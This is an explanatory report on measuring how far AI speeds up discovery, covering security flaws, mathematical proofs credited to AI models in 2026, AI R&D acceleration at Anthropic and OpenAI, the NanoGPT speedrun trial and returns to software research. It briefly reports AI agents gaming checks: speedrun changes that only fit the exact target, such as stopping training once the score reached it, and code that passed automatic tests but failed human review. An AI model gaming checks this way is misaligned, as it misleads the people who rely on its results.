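| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 26 |

At the 2025 pace, finding 36 flaws in cURL would have taken four years. The 2026 flaws were also more serious on average. In 2025, 7 of the 9 flaws were of low severity, compared with 22 of the 36 in 2026, so the number of more serious flaws rose from 2 to 14. But only 3 of those 14 were marked as involving AI. Either many people used AI without mentioning it, or much of the increase in serious flaws came from people looking harder. cURL is also unusual, since in METR's data as a whole, discoveries accelerated less in the more severe categories.

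Attackers never exploit most software flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more recorded flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more flaws that attackers had exploited. The ratio of exploited to recorded flaws therefore fell by about a quarter. This could mean that AI mostly finds flaws no attacker would have exploited, in which case the extra discoveries are worth little, or that engineers are repairing dangerous flaws before anyone attacks, in which case they are very valuable. VulnCheck cautions that exploitation often comes months or years after a flaw is disclosed, so it may be some time before anyone can tell which explanation is right.

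### Algorithms that improved at the old pace

METR tracked seven measures of algorithmic efficiency and saw no clear break in any of them. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and by August 2026 its developers had credited a language model in only one change to its code. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as airline schedules, became 13 percent faster in its 2022 release and 0.6 percent faster in its 2025 release.

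The longest series concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. The best known method multiplies two n × n tables of numbers in roughly n^ω steps when n is very large, and mathematicians measure progress by the exponent ω. The lowest proven value of ω fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024.

METR was puzzled, because AI developers had announced many optimisations of their own. It offered four possible reasons why some fields sped up and others did not:

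- People may simply have spent more on finding flaws. In April Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing them.
- Some problems may suit language models better, because of how the models were trained or because of the problems themselves.
- Companies may keep improvements secret, especially those that make AI cheaper to run.
- The records may be better in some fields than in others, and poor records can hide an acceleration.

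Only the second reason concerns the returns to intelligence. If the first reason explains the difference, the count of flaws mainly measures the size of a budget, and a similar budget might have sped up Stockfish too.

In October an OpenAI model lowered the exponent ω to 2.25, as thezvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI*. This drop was about fifty times as large as all the progress between 2010 and 2024. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it would cut the work by a factor of three if the old and new methods had the same constant multiplier. However, the new method's multiplier may be enormous, and nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. A chart of ω would therefore show a historic acceleration even though computers still multiply matrices the same way as before.

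### Mathematics before and after August

METR had weaker evidence for mathematics than for software. Researchers posted 743 preprints in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, in July 2026, up from 377 in January. METR also counted solutions to problems on five well-known lists, because it did not treat papers as discoveries. AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR called this weak evidence, partly because famous problems are solved so rarely. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

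The following months brought far more:

- On 8 September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts as the second Millennium problem to fall. The model proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.
- On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once.
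- On 26 October it released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes a time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.
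- On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) covers both. They show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the familiar determinant of a matrix.
- On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). The question was whether every operator of a common type, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of that space into itself.

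People solved one Millennium problem in 26 years, and AI models helped to solve two more in eleven weeks. At the old rate, the chance of two solutions in any given eleven weeks would be about 1 in 30,000. METR's lists now clearly show an acceleration, although they overstate the number of discoveries. The Riemann hypothesis was on Hilbert's list of 1900, Smale's of 1998 and the Millennium list, so adding up the lists counts it three times.

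The number of discoveries in the October release also depends on whether one counts papers, problems, claimed solutions or computer-checked proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) audited it four days later. The release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to only 63 percent of the problems (about 234), and a computer had checked complete proofs for 42 percent (about 156).

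OpenAI reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 9 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had complained in a lecture that summer that people announce AI's successes but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe this as a numerator without a denominator, because the number of successes is reported without the number of attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI did not publish which problems the model failed to solve, so outside researchers cannot use the failures to work out what makes a problem hard for AI.

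### Why a problem is old

One way to give important discoveries more weight is to count how many years the problem was open. By that measure, the Riemann hypothesis scores 167 and the Jacobian conjecture 87. But a problem may be old because many people failed to solve it or because hardly anyone tried.

An invented example shows how common the second case could be. Suppose mathematicians posed 1,000 problems 60 years ago. They have worked hard on 100 of them, each with a 2 percent chance of being solved in any year, and neglected the other 900, each with a 0.1 percent chance. Today about 30 of the well-studied problems and 848 of the neglected ones would still be open, so neglected problems would make up about 97 percent of those unsolved after 60 years.

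A problem's age also measures the time since it was posed, while the time gained by solving it depends on how much longer people would have waited for a solution. In the example, the average remaining wait is 50 years for a problem that mathematicians work on and 1,000 years for a neglected one, so an AI that solved one of each would, on average, gain twenty times as many years on the neglected problem.

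Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems before his death in 1996, and they include both kinds. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. On 17 October 2026 it listed 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved (Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*). Bloom has objected to using the full list to measure AI progress. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and that their solutions were simple variations on known techniques.

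Some Erdős problems listed as open had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that on Christmas morning 2025 two young enthusiasts announced that an AI had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search of 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. For those nine, AI found old papers, which is useful but is not the same as making a discovery decades early.

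The website may also distort the record. METR found that the rate of solutions rose in 2024, before AI was solving many of these problems, and had no good explanation. Bloom had launched the site in 2023, and a convenient list probably drew people to problems they would otherwise never have seen.

A neglected problem may need little work to solve. In 2025 a group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the group told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. By that estimate, the human-equivalent time for each result was a few months, however long the problem had been open.

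### Choosing the important problems in advance

A better way to weight problems is to ask experts which ones matter before anyone knows which ones AI will solve, because the result may otherwise influence their answers. In April 2026 Bloom posted a list of the ten most important Erdős problems, which included the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture the following month, so the result could not have influenced Bloom's choice.

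That summer Bloom picked 68 open problems for a benchmark run by Epoch AI. A person's solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality, a tiny share of all the Erdős problems it had solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

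In May a DeepMind system had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems. Its success rate of 2.5 percent is close to Astra's 2.9 percent, but its problems were simply the ones volunteers had already translated into a computer-readable form. A chart that counts solved Erdős problems would give each of these the same weight as one of Bloom's 68.

Epoch's researchers later made more attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the problems in all. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per problem solved. Counting only the successful attempts would put the cost of an important theorem at a few hundred dollars.

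These scores are for August's models, and OpenAI's October results suggest that its unreleased model was much stronger. The list reflects the judgment of one mathematician, Bloom, who acknowledges that others would choose differently. Seven of the 68 problems concern one type of number set that Bloom likes, so one new idea might solve all seven.

The Jacobian counterexample shows that a problem can resist solution for a long time and still have a short answer. The conjecture was about maps built from polynomials, such as one that sends each point (x, y, z) to another point. It held that such a map can always be reversed if it never flattens space around any point, in a precise sense. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that meets this condition but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. The map fits on three lines, and a patient student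 can check it by hand.

Checking the counterexample is much easier than finding it. Tao calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that a general map of this size has 120 adjustable coefficients and must satisfy as many as 1,299 equations, so trying possibilities at random would almost certainly fail. But the finished counterexample uses only algebra that was available in 1939, when the conjecture was posed. The 87 years it took to find one therefore measure how long people failed to look in the right place, and are a poor measure of how much mathematics they needed to invent first.

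### How much sooner the proofs came

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and some experts expected it to stay open much longer. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If people working without AI would have taken until at least 2050, AI brought the proof forward by 24 years or more.

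However, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of about 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. The draft takes a completely different approach, and Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If Masullo would have finished a correct proof in 2028, AI brought the result forward by about two years. If the draft has a fatal error, the gain could be decades. Mathematicians may be able to settle the question by checking the draft, so this is one of the few cases where the counterfactual date could become fairly clear.

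One of October's results is an even more extreme case. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, limits the difference between the number of primes below x and its predicted value to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. The weaker version allows an error of up to about 10^21 in that count, and the full version allows about 10^12.

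Mathematicians had proved nothing close to the weaker version before, and Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented. But Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, which implies the weaker version, arrived 45 days later. The October paper therefore brought the weaker theorem forward by only 45 days, unless Alpöge and Claude relied on that paper. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating's first impression was that the new proof is completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

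Rivals often reached related results within days of each other that autumn. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result a day after Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a related one with Alpöge. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of misconduct, which the company denies. Anthropic's model had found its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days before OpenAI released one. These rivals were all using AI, so the gaps between their results don't show how much time AI saved.

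### Proofs that people do not yet understand

Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program tests every step against basic rules of logic. The proof passed, so the hypothesis is true. But Alpöge admits not fully understanding parts of the argument, and an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

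Until recently, anyone who checked a proof also had to follow it, so a solved problem was a good proxy for new understanding. Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. If an AI solves such a problem without people learning the new mathematics, the count of solved problems goes up, but people don't get much of what made the problem valuable.

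The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in their essay *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that a certificate of correctness does not meet this standard. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

Just knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful too, so "empty" seems too strong. Many theorems assume the hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption, even if no one reads the 17 million lines. The gain is limited, though, because mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues could find no practical use even for the weaker version. Faster methods of testing for primes depend on such results, but engineers already have methods that work just as well in practice.

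An answer can be worth more on its own if it is surprising. Information theory measures the surprise in an answer as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability people gave it beforehand. Confirming something that mathematicians were 99 percent sure of carries about 0.01 bits, while refuting something they were 90 percent sure of carries 3.3 bits. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a surprise of this second kind. Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments lost their support as soon as the refutation was announced, whether or not anyone understood the new algorithm.

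Understanding may also come after a result, sometimes quickly. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample geometrically within days, except for one step that still lacked a satisfying reason. Fortnow reported that researchers also posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Human experts had worked through the 199-page quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They found many familiar ideas in it, and Keating thought people had lacked the courage or foresight to combine them. Alpöge expects the Riemann proof to become far shorter.

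It would help to measure the time from a checked proof to an explanation that other mathematicians can use, as well as the time to discovery. For the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, this took about two weeks. The Riemann hypothesis still has no such explanation, and many of October's 372 problems may never have one, because few people may ever want to read the papers.

Early answers can also discourage the people who would have provided the understanding. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry before those lines had produced new techniques (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*). Noga Alon, of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has given up on them because there is "no point anymore". If Alon would have invented a useful method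 while solving one, that method will now arrive later or never, even though the answer came sooner. But early answers also lead to new work. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture.

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to change how they judge one another's work. STOC, one of their main conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions and listed 1,665 for 2027. The organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. They still let authors use AI, but they now allow each author at most five submissions, publish every submission under its authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work.

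The video tests whether a person has understood the result, which a proof checker cannot do. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory professors has made a similar proposal for hiring. They want committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, with no limit on earlier ones, and to question candidates on how well they understand the works.

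## AI research: measuring how far AI speeds up its own development

AI companies use their models to help build better ones. If this greatly speeds up AI development, it matters for every other field too, because users such as drug developers and mathematicians get better models sooner. Estimates of the effect range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because people measure different things. Some measure how long a single task takes, some count what a researcher produces in a month, and some track how fast the whole field advances.

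### Three kinds of speed-up

Suppose each experiment at an AI company takes a researcher 5 days of thinking and 10 days of coding, then occupies the company's chips for two weeks. A new AI model makes the coding ten times as fast. The researcher's part now takes 6 days instead of 15, so each researcher can prepare 2.5 times as many experiments. But if the chips were already running day and night, the company completes no more experiments than before, and the field advances at the same pace unless researchers use the time they save to choose better experiments.

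Reports often confuse inputs with outputs. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of "research output" for every day its researchers work. The figure in OpenAI's report was 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human labour. Running time is an input, and some of it goes into attempts that fail. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such figures, and that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but its supply of computing power had also grown significantly.

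Lines of code are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model led its staff to merge eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa, of METR, examined what growth in code implies about researchers' productivity. If coding used to take half of their time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that the proportions weren't fixed. A likely reason, given in the discussion of Kwa's post, is that people test more ideas in code when code is quick to write, but find good ones about as often as before.

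If extra code can partly make up for other work, some of the increase becomes progress. If research output is the geometric mean of the two, eight times the code with the same amount of other work would give 2.8 times the research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the code count alone can't show which ones are right.

### The apple-picking model

Agents already improve some AI software without human help, which makes it tempting to count them as extra researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why that can go wrong. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, slowly. An agent is like a robot that picks faster for the same money but reaches only the low branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

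apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples with that money. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose half the apples are within the agent's reach, the human rate is 1 and the agent's rate is 10. At first, money spent on the agent picks apples five times as fast as money spent on people, because the agent is ten times as quick on half of the tree. As the low apples run out, this advantage shrinks. A company should switch to people once the next dollar would do equally well either way, which happens at

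x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ln(9)/10 ≈ 0.22

By then the agent has picked eight-ninths of the low apples, and 56 percent of all the apples remain. People would have had to spend 0.59 units to pick as many alone, so the agent saves 0.37 units. Doubling the agent's budget to 0.44 units adds work worth only 0.09 units of human spending, less than half of what the extra agent time costs. Even an unlimited budget would raise the agent's total only to 0.69 units. By contrast, doubling the human budget always doubles the work done by this measure, because people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples with each unit they spend.

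An agent that does a week of human work therefore can't do two weeks' work by running twice. As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty put agents' contribution to well-studied optimisation problems at between a week and a month of professional labour. An agent will also look much weaker on software that another agent has already improved. In the model, earlier human work doesn't have this effect, because people make easy and hard improvements in equal proportion.

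In most economic models of AI research, better AI raises the pace of progress and the higher pace lasts. In the apple-picking model, a new agent brings a one-time jump, after which people continue making progress at the old proportional rate. If companies released agents with a longer reach every few months, the jumps together would look like steady acceleration, but only for as long as the reach kept growing.

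In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 percent faster. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, cut training time by 21 percent in a similar setting, where two of the AI contributions saved about 1 percent each. Several companies later adopted Muon for much larger models.

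The model leaves out the possibility that human discoveries create new work that agents can do. For example, a new training method has settings to tune and code to streamline, and agents are good at both. If each human idea creates more of this work, agents could keep contributing as long as people keep having ideas. The model also leaves out people who work with agents and the shortage of chips for experiments.

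### The NanoGPT trial

The expenditure horizon measures an agent's capability as the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress. In the example above, it is about 0.69 units, well above the 0.37 units that the agent saves. At the horizon, the agent saves nothing because a person would make the same progress for the same money.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants had reduced the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026.

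METR first estimated how much human labor it takes to speed up training. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements, which together cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record, and raised those estimates because they tended to be too low. The result was about 16 hours per 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The labor needed for each 1 percent stayed surprisingly steady even as training became twice as fast.

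METR then gave six AI models up to about $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster. For comparison, people had put in about $250,000 worth of work over the whole contest.

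The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A fourfold error in the human cost can change a horizon fourfold in one direction, and a smaller error can change it more than tenfold in the other. With the lowest human cost, the order of the two models also reverses.

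The contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes behind about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model's score reached it. The maintainer's favourite change was a better way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying where the time went.

Some features of the trial made agents look worse than they were. They had 32 chips available throughout, and experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of most runs' cost, while the human estimate counted only labour. The March record also included some work by agents, so some of the easiest improvements had already been made. METR expects that a more economical setup would cut the cost but probably wouldn't increase the gains.

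The contest is also a poor measure of how much a shortage of chips slows research. One contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", which is plausible when a test takes two minutes, but a company may need to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn whether an idea works in its largest models. Both leading models in the trial now have successors, so the horizons are already out of date.

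### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to long extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI speeding up the development of its own successors.

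METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI, so that help multiplied its pace by roughly 1.7.

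Whether AI caused a speedup is the hardest part to check, because progress can also speed up when people discover a better method. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI links the faster gains to new training methods and to giving models more computation per answer, neither of which requires AI to do the research. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

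METR said its estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, in which case Anthropic might have been catching up while the field advanced at much the same pace. METR also said the estimate could be too low if growing automation is already raising the pace.

Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't assess it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

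Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The apple-picking model would fit a single jump, but it would fit a lasting change of pace only if each new AI model reached higher than the last.

OpenAI has published more numbers, but they mostly measure activity. The average amount of agent work per researcher rose from half a working day per day in May to 5.7 working days in October, about 11 times as much. Since August 2025, its models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch's index, compared with the 14 that Epoch estimates for the best models generally, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).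 That is only 17 percent faster, though the comparison is rough and most of the growth in agent use came too late to affect many of the models compared. If the extra agent work is productive, the models should improve faster over the next year.

OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, to 46 percent, and that their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of this rise could come from a change in what researchers delegate. If they stop giving agents the kinds of task that usually fail, the success rate rises even with the same model. The rate could also understate progress, because researchers may delegate harder work as models improve.

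The tasks don't all matter equally, either. OpenAI's agents spend very little of their effort on high-level planning. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Two months later, those who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is a small sign that the agents can now help with harder ideas.

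### What staff report and what trials find

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double their figure for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain in individual productivity isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

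OpenAI's survey was more useful because it asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.7. By the same reasoning, they multiply the value of the computing power by about 1.4. These multipliers also rest on hypothetical answers, but they are far below 12. They are closer to the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from spring 2026, that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

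A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed AI, yet afterwards they believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

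That result applied to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code unusually well. In February, METR (2026) reported newer data suggesting that AI now speeds programmers up. But by then the trial had become less reliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would hate to do by hand. If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's work and makes no difference to the rest, for example, it cuts 100 hours of work to 75. But if the programmer holds back every task that AI helps with, the trial finds no gain.

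The time to finish a task also doesn't measure the quality of the result. When METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt a few tasks from the first trial, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's staff still report a milder version of the problem, in which work that looks finished contains mistakes and needs substantial correction. A company that counts such work as complete will overestimate its researchers' productivity unless it subtracts the time they spend repairing it.

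### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A twofold speed-up could lead to a much larger one if AI did all the research, because more efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could find further improvements. Whether this process would accelerate or fade depends on the return to software research, which economists call r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

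Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers at work. Then each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the fifth takes 7 months when r is 1.2, and 21 months when r is 0.8. When r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. A modest difference in r can therefore determine whether progress slows down or keeps accelerating until it meets some other limit.

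Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much research effort went into past progress. Cunningham and Shetty sketch a history in which 10,000 person-years of work made AI software perhaps 10,000 times as efficient. Counting from the first person-year, effort and efficiency both grew 10,000-fold, so they doubled the same number of times and r is 1. If the true effort was 3,000 person-years, r is 1.15, and if it was 30,000, r is 0.89.

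The NanoGPT contest has the same problem, despite much better records. Total spending on human labour grew from about $50,000 to $250,000 (2.3 doublings) while training became 2.3 times as fast (1.2 doublings), which gives an r of about 0.5. But the contestants also used published research, whose cost METR couldn't count. If that research had cost $1 million before this period began, total effort would have grown by only a quarter of a doubling, and r would be almost 5.

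Scarce chips make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose research output is the geometric mean of researchers' work and experiments, and the number of experiments can't grow. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise output by only 41 percent, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If every idea needed its own experiment, no value of r would be high enough. But with more efficient software, many experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined data from four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one version of their analysis, researchers could readily make up for a shortage of computing power, but they hardly could in another version, in which experiments had to grow along with the largest models.

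A further objection is that extra copies of a human-level researcher can't replace a better one. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of a particular useful idea in a given year. If 1,000 people think independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them finds it that year. But 1,000 copies of the same AI model may share a blind spot, in which case none of them finds it. Estimates of r come from the work of people with different training and interests, so they may overstate what identical copies could achieve.

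Someone who expects rapid acceleration can reply that software research makes models more capable as well as cheaper, so each generation can find improvements that the last one could not. Progress then accelerates only if each generation adds more to the next one's capability than it gained itself. Suppose a new generation can find a further 10 percent of all possible improvements, and these let the next generation find another 8 percent, the one after that 6.4 percent, and so on. The gains shrink and add up to 50 percent. If the second gain were 12 percent instead, and later gains grew at the same rate, they would keep growing until no improvements were left. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that the outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody has measured.

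The NanoGPT trial gives some evidence that better models matter more than extra effort by weaker ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped making even apparent progress early on, and spending more money on them didn't help. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were still finding improvements after thousands of dollars. But METR gave each model one long run instead of many independent ones, and all of them were well short of human level on this problem. An AI company could test this more directly by giving many separate copies of its previous model ten times the budget of its current one and checking whether they find the same improvements.

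## Measures in money: hours saved, prices paid and economic output

A solved problem and a faster training run have no common unit, but economists can try to value both in money. They can multiply the hours AI saves by people's wages, study what buyers pay for better models, or measure the gain to consumers and the whole economy.

### Adding up hours

The usual way to add up savings is Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy with competitive markets, a small improvement at a task raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the improvement times the task's share of total costs. For several tasks, the effects add up:

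growth in A = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

When AI improves a task, the percentage gain in total factor productivity equals the task's share of costs multiplied by the percentage improvement at that task. Economists can calculate this gain without knowing who uses the task's output. For example, if writing medical notes accounts for 0.5 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent more productive, the economy becomes 0.05 percent more productive.

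Large savings are harder to add up. Suppose a clinic's staff work 100 hours a week, 10 of them on notes, and AI cuts the 10 hours to 2. The clinic can see the same patients in 92 hours, so output per hour rises by 8.7 percent. For large savings, economists often use logarithms. Here the logarithm of output per hour rises by 0.10 × ln 5, or 0.16, which is an increase of about 17 percent. That figure assumes that the staff still spend 10 hours a week on notes, write five times as many, and get some use out of the extra ones.

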